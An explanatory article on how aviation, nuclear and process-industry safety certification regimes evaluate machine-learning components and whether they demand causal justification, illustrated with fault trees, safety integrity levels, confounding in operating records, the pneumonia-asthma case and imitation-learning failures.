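# How Aviation, Nuclear and Process Safety Standards Assess Machine Learning, and Whether They Require Causal Justification

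## What does certification ask for, and where do causes come in?

In safety certification, an independent body examines evidence about a product, process or service and gives written assurance that it meets stated requirements. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. Nuclear and chemical plants go through comparable reviews under other names, such as licensing or the assessment of a safety report. These reviews were developed for systems that people design from known principles, such as valves, relays, wiring, and programs in which someone wrote each line to meet a requirement. Manufacturers and plant operators now also want to use machine learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data.

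An ML component can pass demanding tests even when nobody can explain why it works. Do the safety regimes require a causal explanation, or do they accept good measured performance without one? The answer matters most when the component triggers or chooses a mitigation, because anyone who relies on a mitigation is relying on a claim about what it will change. A mitigation is an action that prevents an accident or limits its harm, such as shutting down a reactor, warning a crew or steering an aircraft away from another.

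### Who applies, who judges, and what binds them

In aviation, the manufacturer usually applies for certification, and the regulator assesses the application. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. A nuclear plant's operator answers to a national nuclear regulator. In Britain, the operator of a large chemical site writes a safety report, and inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assess it.

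Laws, standards and means of compliance bind these parties in different ways. Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness code is law. It requires a manufacturer to design an airliner's systems so that any catastrophic failure is extremely improbable and does not result from a single failure, but it does not specify how to show this. Industry committees write more detailed standards, such as ARP 4754 for aircraft systems and DO-178 for airborne software, which have no legal force of their own. A means of compliance is a method that the regulator has announced it will accept for showing that a design meets the law, and it can include following a standard. For section 25.1309, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) cites ARP 4754 and DO-178 as suitable guidelines. It describes what it offers as "acceptable means, but not the only means", so applicants may propose something else.

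The process industries (oil refining, chemicals, gas and similar trades) have the same layers. Their main standard is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a sector version of the general standard IEC 61508. English law requires companies to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and Ladkin (2008) describes how HSE uses IEC 61508 as a measure of whether they have done so. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* tells assessors to compare a site's measures with IEC 61511 "or equivalent standard", which can even be the company's own. Where a government has set its own requirements, those take precedence over the standard, according to the 2003 text of IEC 61511 that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009). (A newer edition appeared in 2016.)

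Searching the statutes for the word "causal" would reveal very little about whether causal evidence is required, because the law requires a safe result and the regulator decides what evidence shows it. A regulator can therefore insist on causal evidence even if no clause mentions it. The FAA, for example, reserves the right to require "additional substantiation" even from an applicant who has followed its published method. A regulator can also accept a new kind of evidence without a new law.

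### From hazards to a safety case

The regimes differ more in vocabulary than in procedure. Engineers begin by identifying hazards. In aviation, they list each function of the aircraft and work out what would happen if it failed. In a process plant, a team often does a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), going through the design pipe by pipe and considering the effects of flow that is too high, too low or reversed.

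They then grade each hazard by severity. The table lists the FAA's severity classes and the order of magnitude of the probability it allows for each. The last column shows the development assurance level (DAL), the level of rigour that ARP 4754 assigns to each class.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
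| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The FAA traces the figure for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, to a rough calculation from the certification of Concorde. British officials in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the rate equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ each. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under it and the qualitative rules have had an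 acceptable record.

Under those qualitative rules, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, including one for cases in which "the physics of a theoretical failure is so implausible" that the agency can agree it will never occur. The FAA can therefore accept an argument from mechanism where it would not accept a probability alone.

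Process plants grade the protective function instead, by safety integrity level (SIL). Most such functions sit idle until something goes wrong, so the measure is the average probability that the function fails when a demand comes. A function that works continuously, or that faces demands more than about once a year, gets a rate per hour. Intertek (2026), a certification company, reprints the bands from IEC 61508:

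| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Process plants rarely need SIL 4. The IEC 61511 text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted directs designers to avoid it where they reasonably can, for instance by making the process safer, because such performance is so hard to achieve and maintain.

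The grade determines how the engineers build and verify the part. They can test a simple device in every state. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and it instead accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. For software, this work includes checking that the tests have exercised all of the code's structure.

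Finally, the applicant has to argue from all this evidence that the system is safe enough. In many industries this argument takes the form of a safety case, a structured set of claims, each supported by reasoning and evidence. The argument is rarely entirely quantitative. According to *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for measuring ML performance one situation at a time, complete statistics for a whole system are usually neither available nor required in industrial practice. Engineers quantify selected components and reason qualitatively about the rest.

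### A fault tree for a pressure trip

Analysts consider causes almost from the start of this procedure. HSE's guidance on control systems starts from the hazards "and the mechanisms which can initiate them". The standard tool for tracing mechanisms is the fault tree. In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the analyst starts from an undesired event and works backwards to its causes. At each step, according to Rausand (2005), the analyst looks for the "immediate, necessary, and sufficient" events that would produce the event above them in the tree.

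For example, a vessel may have a high-pressure trip, in which a sensor reads the pressure, a logic unit compares it with a limit, and a valve shuts off the feed when the reading exceeds that limit. The undesired event is pressure above what the vessel can bear. This happens only if the pressure surges and the trip fails, and each of these has its own causes. Figures without a cited source are illustrative.

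- **A surge occurs**, if either
  - the ordinary control system fails (0.09 times a year), or
  - someone blocks the outlet (0.01 times a year).
- **The trip fails when the surge comes**, if
  - the sensor has failed (probability 0.002), or
  - the logic unit has failed (0.0001), or
  - the valve does not close (0.006).

The 0.09 comes from the standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards text does not let a designer claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system, which is about 0.09 a year over 8,760 hours. The trip's probabilities depend on how often it is tested. A seized valve goes unnoticed until a demand or a test. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance that such a hidden failure is already present therefore grows with time. If these failures arise at a rate λ per year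 and the interval between tests is T years, the chance rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, and averages λT/2. A valve with λ = 0.012 and a yearly test therefore has an average probability of 0.006.

Small probabilities add when any one cause is enough to produce an event, and multiply when the event needs several independent causes together. Surges occur 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1 times a year. The trip fails on 0.002 + 0.0001 + 0.006 = 0.0081 of demands, which is within the SIL 2 band. Overpressure requires both a surge and a trip failure, so it occurs 0.1 × 0.0081 = 0.00081 times a year, or about once in 1,200 years. If the trip is tested only every second year, its probability of failure doubles to about 0.016 and it drops to SIL 1.

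Adding an alarm lets an operator close a separate valve by hand. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the right action. (The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew error.) If the alarm has its own sensor, the overpressure rate falls tenfold, to once in about 12,000 years. If the alarm and the trip share a sensor, a fault in that sensor disables both, and the rate falls only to once in about 3,800 years. The components are equally reliable in both cases. The rates differ only because of what causes what, and somebody has to know that before multiplying the probabilities.

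The tree has to stop at some level of detail, though. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US nuclear regulator, calls this level the limit of resolution. It advises stopping at components for which failure data exist, and below that level the analysts "assume no knowledge". The 0.006 for the valve is such a number. Safety engineering has therefore long accepted some parts on their record, without demanding a causal account of their failures.

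A learned model is only partly comparable to a valve, however. Valve data come from many copies doing similar work, and engineers know roughly how valves stick (corrosion, deposits), so they have some idea of when the data no longer apply. A learned model's errors look more like those caused by design mistakes, such as a wrong rule in a program, which produces a failure every time the same conditions recur. The IEC 61511 text notes that engineers can assess many such systematic causes only qualitatively.

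### What a learned component is

Most ML components submitted for certification are built with supervised learning. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a process in which the developer supplies data with the desired outputs, and the model learns to compute those outputs from the data. Suppose a chemical company has records of 10,000 batches, each with the temperatures, pressures and feed rates during the batch and a label for whether the batch overheated. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, from a handful in a simple regression to millions or more in a neural network. During training, a computer changes these numbers little by little to make the formula's outputs match the labels as closely as it can.

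The records it uses for this are the training data. The developers keep other records back as test data. A model can do well on the training data by memorising them, so only its score on the test data gives an estimate of how it will do on new batches. That estimate is reliable only if the new batches resemble the old ones.

Tambon and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where programmers write the rules. In ML the rules are learned from data, so a specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. In 2021 they found no method for certifying such software. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that aviation's dedicated standard, a joint effort of the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE, was still a draft in October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

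A learned model could replace the fixed pressure limit in the fault tree above. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) show one way to handle this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They use HAZOP and fault trees to derive a target for the ML component from the whole system's safety target, then estimate the probability that the component misclassifies a random input. They use causal reasoning down to the component's boundary, but assess the component itself statistically.

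Proposed safety cases for neural networks often have the same structure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) presents one for a network in an automated parking system, with arguments that the data are appropriate, the design and training are sound, and the tests verify the result. An assessor could accept all these claims without learning why the network's answers should stay right in a car park unlike those in the data.

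### Causal justification

That missing piece is causal justification, meaning grounds for believing that a model's output will stay right when someone acts on it or when conditions change. Those grounds can come from a known mechanism, as they do for the fixed-limit trip. Pressure puts stress on the steel, the steel gives way at a stress that engineers can calculate, and closing the valve stops the feed that is raising the pressure. Each of these links would hold even in conditions that don't appear in the plant's records.

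Causal justification can also come from a controlled experiment. Engineers who do not understand why a chemical stops a runaway reaction can inject it into randomly chosen test batches and compare them with the rest. The random choice ensures that the two groups do not otherwise differ systematically. Engineers can conclude less about untested conditions from an experiment than from a well-understood mechanism, but an experiment can reveal that they have got the mechanism wrong. Certification already draws on both kinds of evidence. The FAA expects applicants to derive the effects of a failure by analysis and, where necessary, to back them up with ground, flight or simulator tests.

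The best-known version of this distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates three kinds of question. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely it is that the pressure is high if the gauge reads high. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we see x. Intervention concerns what happens if someone sets x, written P(y | do(x)). Pushing the needle up by hand does not change the pressure, even if needle and pressure have agreed in every record. A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened, such as whether a vessel that burst would have held if the trip had acted ten seconds sooner. Supervised learning from ordinary operating records yields associations, which in general cannot settle questions about intervention, and even experiments do not always settle counterfactuals. Answering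 these questions then requires added assumptions about what causes what.

Causal justification differs from explainability, the ability to give users understandable and reliable information on how an ML component produces its results, though people often confuse the two. An explanation tool might show that a model's alarm depended mostly on one vibration sensor. It cannot show whether the vibration causes the failure, results from it, or merely tends to accompany it, because the tool examines the model and not the machine. Even a thoroughly opaque component can have good causal support if engineers already understand what it computes.

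This happens when an ML component imitates a known function. For example, engineers might use the equations of flight to compute a huge table of evasive manoeuvres, then train a neural network to reproduce it in less memory. The table's causal justification applies to the network to the extent that the network reproduces the table accurately. Engineers can check this at any entry, including entries for situations that no aircraft has yet met. A network that finds runways in camera images imitates a known function in a looser sense. Nobody can write that function down as equations, but a person can look at any image and say whether the network is right.

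Other components learn a relation that nobody has written down. If a model predicts from two hundred sensor readings that a batch will overheat in two hours, there is no table to check the prediction against, and no expert can confirm it from the readings. The only reference is what happened to past batches, and it becomes less reliable once the plant acts on the warnings. If staff cool a batch in response to an alarm and the batch does not overheat, they cannot tell from that batch whether the alarm was right.

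## How can an accurate model recommend the wrong action?

A model trained on operating records learns how often an outcome followed certain conditions while staff and controllers did their usual work. Using its predictions to change that work also changes the conditions that produced the records. The model can therefore be accurate on every record, including those held back for testing, and still recommend the wrong action.

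### Pressure excursions, worked in full

Suppose a chemical plant has records of 2,000 pressure excursions, episodes in which the pressure left its normal range. Of these, 1,000 were severe and 1,000 were moderate. Operators step in when an excursion looks dangerous, so they stepped in on 950 of the severe ones and 100 of the moderate ones. When operators step in, 0.1% of excursions end in a release of hazardous material. When they do not, the figure is 20% for severe excursions and 3% for moderate ones. These numbers are illustrative, and the table includes fractions of a release because it shows expected values.

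| Excursions | Operators stepped in | Releases | Operators did not | Releases | Overall release rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe | 950 | 0.95 | 50 | 10 | 10.95 in 1,000, or 1.1% |
| 1,000 moderate | 100 | 0.1 | 900 | 27 | 27.1 in 1,000, or 2.7% |

A developer now trains a model to predict releases from severity. The model predicts that severe excursions are less than half as likely to end in a release as moderate ones. A test on 300 held-back records of each kind would find, on average, about 3 releases after severe excursions and 8 after moderate ones, which would support the prediction. The data and arithmetic are correct, and the model correctly estimates how often severe excursions ended in a release at this plant, given how the operators behaved.

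But the plant manager, who is short of staff, wants to know which excursions operators can safely leave alone. If the manager relies on the ranking and withdraws operators from severe excursions, the release rate during those excursions rises from 1.1% to 20%.

In Pearl's notation, the model estimates P(release | severe), while the manager needs P(release | severe, do(no intervention)). The recorded rate is an average of two very different risks, weighted by how often operators stepped in:

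0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.011

Withdrawing the operators changes the weights to 0 and 1. A model that has only ever produced the average gives no warning of this.

The correct calculation compares the two actions at the same severity. Intervening lowers the risk from a severe excursion by 20 − 0.1 = 19.9 percentage points and the risk from a moderate one by 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 points, so the reduction is almost seven times as large for a severe excursion. If the operators still have time for 1,050 interventions per 2,000 excursions, the totals are as follows.

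| How operators use 1,050 interventions | Expected releases per 2,000 excursions |
|---|---|
| As in the records | 38 |
| Moderate excursions first, following the model | 191 |
| Severe excursions first | 30 |

Comparing attended with unattended excursions without regard to severity would not have been enough. Of the 950 that operators left alone, 37 ended in a release, which is 3.9%. Yet if operators never stepped in at all, the rate would be 11.5%, the average of 20% and 3%. The 3.9% is too low because operators had mostly left the moderate excursions alone. Severity is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the action and the outcome. Where severity s is the only confounder, the risk under an action a is

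P(release | do(a)) = Σₛ P(release | a, s) × P(s)

which takes the risk at each level of severity and averages over how common each level is.

This calculation requires a record of whether operators intervened in each excursion, which an archive of sensor readings may not include. It also requires some severe excursions that operators left alone. The example has 50, of which 10 led to releases, giving a rate of 20% with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. If operators had intervened in all 1,000, the records would contain no data on what happens when a severe excursion is left alone, however many years they covered.

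The hardest requirement to meet is that severity must capture everything that both influenced the operators' decisions and affected the outcome. The operators may have left those 50 excursions alone because the pressure was already falling, in which case the true risk of leaving a typical severe excursion alone is above 20%. Or a second emergency may have kept them busy and also made a release more likely, in which case the true risk is below 20%. The table is the same either way, so an analyst would have to ask the operators. For the same reason, adding "operator stepped in" to the model's inputs solves the problem only if no other confounder remains.

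### Box on operating records

Statisticians faced this problem in agriculture and industry long before machine learning. In *Quality improvement, an expanding domain for the application of the scientific method*, George Box, a statistician who had worked in the chemical industry, recounts how Ronald Fisher came to the Rothamsted agricultural station in 1919 to analyse some seventy years of wheat yields and rainfall. Fisher became very good at this analysis, but countless disturbing factors had affected such "happenstance" data, so he turned to controlled experiments.

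Box applied the lesson to regression, the fitting of a formula to records, in his 1966 paper "Use and Abuse of Regression". He wrote that anyone who wants to know how a system responds to interference has to interfere, and "not just passively observe it" (quoted in MacTutor's *Quotations George Box*).

Box did not reject regression on operating records. Thirty years later, in *Quality Quandaries* (1996), he wrote that a fitted model may be useful for predicting future values of a series and still be "totally misleading" about what causes what. Such predictions work while the plant keeps running as before. That may be enough for a model that estimates product quality between laboratory tests, but the manager in the excursion example also needs to know what causes what.

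### Records from a plant under control

In most plants, the confounding comes from automatic controllers as well as people. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) retells an example by the chemical engineer John MacGregor. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, and operators return some of the condensed product to the top of the column as reflux. More reflux makes the product purer. But in records from a column under automatic control, more reflux went with lower purity, because the controller and the operators raised the reflux whenever purity fell. Someone who knew no chemical engineering would wrongly conclude from these records that reflux harms separation.

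The reversed sign follows from a little algebra. Leave out delays, and let y be the purity and u the reflux, both measured from their normal values. Purity depends on reflux and on outside disturbances d, such as changes in the feed, so y = βu + d, where β is the positive effect that the engineers want to know. The controller raises reflux when purity drops, so u = −κy + r. Here κ is the strength of its response, and r is any test signal that the engineers add on purpose, independently of d. Solving the two equations gives

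- y = (βr + d) / (1 + βκ)
- u = (r − κd) / (1 + βκ)

With enough data, a regression of purity on reflux then has the slope

(β·V_r − κ·V_d) / (V_r + κ²·V_d)

where V_r and V_d are the variances of the test signal and the disturbances. Without a test signal the slope is −1/κ. It depends entirely on the controller's setting and not at all on the column. Take β = 1, κ = 2 and V_d = 1. The regression then gives −0.5 with no test signal, 0 when V_r is 2, and 0.5 when V_r is 8. Even this last figure is only half the true effect, and more data of the same kind would not improve it.

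Because the test signal r is independent of the disturbances, engineers can still get a correct answer by using only the part of each variable that moves with r. The covariance of y with r, divided by the covariance of u with r, is exactly β, however small the test signal, though a weak signal requires more data. Statisticians call a signal used this way an instrumental variable. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses an injected signal as one because ordinary least squares can be biased under feedback.

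Control engineers call the general task closed-loop identification, which means working out how a process behaves from data recorded while its controller is running. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) surveyed the subject and reported that common methods failed and that engineers were confused about whether the task was possible. It also noted that some standard methods return the inverse of the controller instead of the process. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives the same result for data in which noise is much stronger than any deliberate signal.

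One of their examples shows how little a perfect fit can prove. A process follows y(t) + a·y(t−1) = b·u(t−1) + e(t), where e is random noise, and its controller sets u(t) = g·y(t). Substituting for u gives

y(t) = (bg − a)·y(t−1) + e(t)

The records can therefore determine only the combination bg − a, even when g is known. Suppose the combination is 0.3 and g is −0.5. Then b = 0.4 with a = −0.5 fits perfectly, and so does b = −0.4 with a = −0.1. Both models predict the plant's ordinary running equally well, but they disagree about whether raising u raises or lowers y. Engineers can determine a and b separately using either of the two kinds of grounds that make up causal justification. They can run an experiment by switching between two controller settings, or they can learn the value of a from another source, such as the physics of the process.

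Gustavsson and colleagues also point out that if the controller is linear, constant and free of noise, no test on the finished records can establish whether they were sufficient to identify the process. An assessor therefore has to know how the developer obtained the data.

Records collected under feedback can still be useful. The journal version, *Identification of processes in closed loop* (1977), reports that prediction-error methods, which choose the model with the smallest one-step prediction errors, give correct answers in a number of feedback cases, and that these answers are not necessarily less accurate than those obtained without feedback. The methods need a varied enough input and a model flexible enough to describe the noise as well as the process. In an exercise from Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), students test this on 10,000 measurements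 from a known system. A model with the right structure for the process but no description of the noise turns out very different from the true system, while one that also describes the noise comes very close. Spectral analysis, another common method, produces a false peak with low estimated uncertainty, so a narrow confidence interval does not rule out this kind of error.

Feedback creates a correlation between inputs and noise, and this is still a problem when the model is a neural network. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) handles it by building a copy of the known controller into the model. That works because they know what the controller does, but nobody can write down an operator's habits so precisely.

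Changing a plant's controller can also make old records obsolete, and installing a learned model that acts on the plant is such a change. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where a new controller changed the data so much that earlier experiments were no longer relevant for modelling, and the engineers needed new data.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known case of confounding by action comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical formula.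 (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A hospital that relied on the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. The asthmatics correspond to the severe excursions in the plant example, and intensive care corresponds to the operator's intervention.

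The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could repair the asthma error, for example by retraining without asthmatics, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks contained. The networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they received aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but a person could see and correct its weight for asthma.

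Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 patients. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

The model's readability helped because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. It would have helped much less with an unfamiliar combination of two hundred sensor readings. The records could not supply the corrected weight, since few asthmatics had gone without intensive care. The researchers suggested setting the weight to zero or redrawing it by expert judgement. People noticed the danger in time and nobody sent asthmatics home on a model's advice, so the case provides no measurement of harm.

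### Monitoring after deployment can miss the harm

In the excursion example, the plant would discover its mistake after several releases, because severe excursions would turn out far worse than the model predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proved that monitoring a model's accuracy in service does not always catch such errors.

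In the paper's main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It decides to treat only those who are predicted by a model to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose, for illustration, that with treatment 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months, and that without treatment the 40% falls to 25%. The gap between the groups then widens from 20 points to 35. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because withholding treatment has caused more deaths in the group it predicted would die sooner. Similarly, if a plant stopped maintaining the pumps with the worst forecasts, more of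 those pumps would fail and the forecasts would appear to be confirmed.

The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. In that setting, a rise in AUC after deployment can mean harm or benefit, depending on the old policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In simulations, some models with good scores were harmful even without extreme treatment effects.

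They also show that if a model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match actual frequencies, both before and after people start acting on it, then wherever it changed the treatment, the change made no difference to the outcome. Suppose a plant's model correctly predicts that a severe excursion has a 20% chance of causing a release if nobody intervenes. Operators respond to every warning, and only 0.1% of these excursions end in a release, so the model appears to exaggerate the risk two hundredfold. A regulator who checked only calibration might therefore withdraw a warning system that was preventing releases.

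For medicine, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model and compares how their patients fare. Such a trial measures the effect of using the model, which no score on past records can do.

### Causal confusion and shortcuts

In the examples so far, a model predicts an outcome and a person decides what to do. In imitation learning, the model copies the decision itself. A developer records what an expert observes and does, then trains a model to produce the same action from the same observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that such a model can mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. For example, suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that receives images including the dashboard can match the recorded braking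 almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because nobody has braked yet and the light is off. A network with the dashboard masked out has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and it drives well.

They tested this on simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the model's input. In Pong, the models with this extra input had smaller errors on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when they played. Other researchers had earlier found the same reversal in a driving experiment in a near-photorealistic video game, where the extra input was the car's recent path.

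| Measure | With the car's history | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out records (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the difference in collisions alone would be weak evidence. But the model with the better test score did worse on every measure of actual driving. De Haan and colleagues' solution was again a form of experiment. They proposed training models that rely on different sets of inputs, then letting them act, or asking the expert what to do in chosen situations, to find out which set is right. They also noted that the confusion does no harm as long as conditions in use match those in training, which is why ordinary testing misses it.

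Researchers have kept finding new instances of this problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines models that rely on their own previous action, and describes the problem as widespread. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports similar confusion in models that learn a goal from people's preferences, across three robot tasks and even with large numbers of comparisons. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still calls this family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning". It mentions that some researchers attribute the problems to covariate shift (inputs in use that differ from those in training) rather than causal confusion. Under either explanation, a good score on recorded demonstrations does not establish that the model will act well, so the dispute makes little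 difference to an assessor.

Guo and colleagues' own example is a problem that more data cannot fix. They train a small network to correct a large robot model by predicting the difference between a human operator's action and the large model's action. They prove that if the small network also receives the large model's action as an input, its task becomes identical to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. The small network can then cancel the large model's contribution, including its skill. They left that input out after considering what causes the operator to intervene.

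These failures are examples of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanied the right answer in training but has no necessary connection with it. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the bowl instead of the cup, and succeed until someone moves the bowl. The pneumonia data also contained a shortcut. Hospitals had coded a blood test as zero when nobody had measured it or doctors assumed a normal result, and the model treated zero as a sign of low risk. Caruana and colleagues inferred that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If a hospital began testing everyone, the model would lose that clue even though patients' health had not changed.

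### When accuracy is enough

Confounding by action does not arise in pure detection, where a model identifies something that already exists, such as a runway in a camera image or a crack in a photograph of a weld. Whether the model is right does not depend on what anyone does next. A detector can even trigger a mitigation safely if engineers know on other grounds what the mitigation does. For example, when a model detects that the pressure is above the limit, engineers can use the physics of the vessel to justify closing the feed valve. A forecast that the excursion will end in a release is different, because whether it comes true depends on how people respond.

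Detectors can still rely on shortcuts, so their developers need test data that separate accidental pairings like the cup and the bowl. In a plant, the controller can also hide a fault from the detector by compensating for it, which keeps the main readings normal. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) addresses this masking in a simulated chemical plant by adding a small test signal and examining how the whole control loop responds.

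A model that imitates a known function, such as the computed table of evasive manoeuvres, is also free of the problem. Engineers can experiment on the function by varying one input while holding the others fixed, so the training data need not contain accidental associations. Imitating a human driver is different because the recordings contain only the situations the driver got into.

Data from controlled tests avoid the problem because engineers set the conditions themselves, so no operator's judgement links the conditions to the outcome. The boiling experiments used to set some nuclear reactor limits are an example. A model trained on such data may still be wrong outside the range tested.

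That range is a serious limitation for mitigations, because the most informative experiments are often not allowed. Caruana and colleagues observe that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to get better training data, and no plant would withdraw its operators from randomly chosen severe excursions. Process engineers work within similar limits. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) adds a probing signal only as far as set limits on the output allow. The simulated plant in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* has a reactor that could run away if its temperature were disturbed, so the test signal is applied to the purge gas setpoint instead, at an amplitude too low to violate the safety interlocks. Such experiments measure how a plant responds to small disturbances near normal operation, but a mitigation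 has to work far from those conditions.

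## Why do learned models not fit the existing standards?

Engineers often cannot test a mitigation under the conditions it is meant for. For conventional aircraft systems, they specify in advance what the system must do under those conditions, then check that the finished system does it. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how three standards, each with an American and a European number, organise this work. Engineers follow ARP4761A/ED-135 to work out how each function could fail and how serious that would be. They use ARP4754B/ED-79B to turn the results into requirements and allocate these to individual software and hardware items. DO-178C/ED-12C then covers the development of each software item.

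### From a requirement to a line of code and back

An illustrative example is a horn that warns of a loss of cabin pressure. Pilots measure cabin pressure as the altitude at which the outside air would have the same pressure.

- System requirement: warn the crew before thin air impairs them.
- High-level software requirement: in flight, sound the horn when the cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet.
- Low-level software requirement: turn the horn on if the altitude reading is above 10,000, the aircraft is airborne and the sensor is working.
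- Code: `horn = altitude > 10000 and airborne and sensor_ok`

For critical software, DO-178C requires records that link each of these steps to the next in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links down from the requirements to check that the programmers left none out, and up from the code to check that every line has a reason to be there. Testers write their tests from the requirements, so the records link each test to a requirement as well.

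Engineers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Holloway stresses in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that this is a check on the tests, not another kind of testing. The required coverage depends on the software's level.

| Level | Coverage required | Tests needed for the horn |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | None |
| C | Every statement runs at least once | 1 |
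| B | Every decision also comes out both ways | 2 |
| A | Each condition also affects the outcome on its own | 4 |

The Level A measure is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For the horn, it needs four tests. One makes all three conditions true, and each of the others makes a different condition false. Testing every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions joined in the same way, MC/DC needs 11 tests, while testing every combination needs 1,024. Holloway recounts that the standard's committee wanted to explore all the logic of Level A software but considered exhaustive testing impractical, so it chose MC/DC as a compromise.

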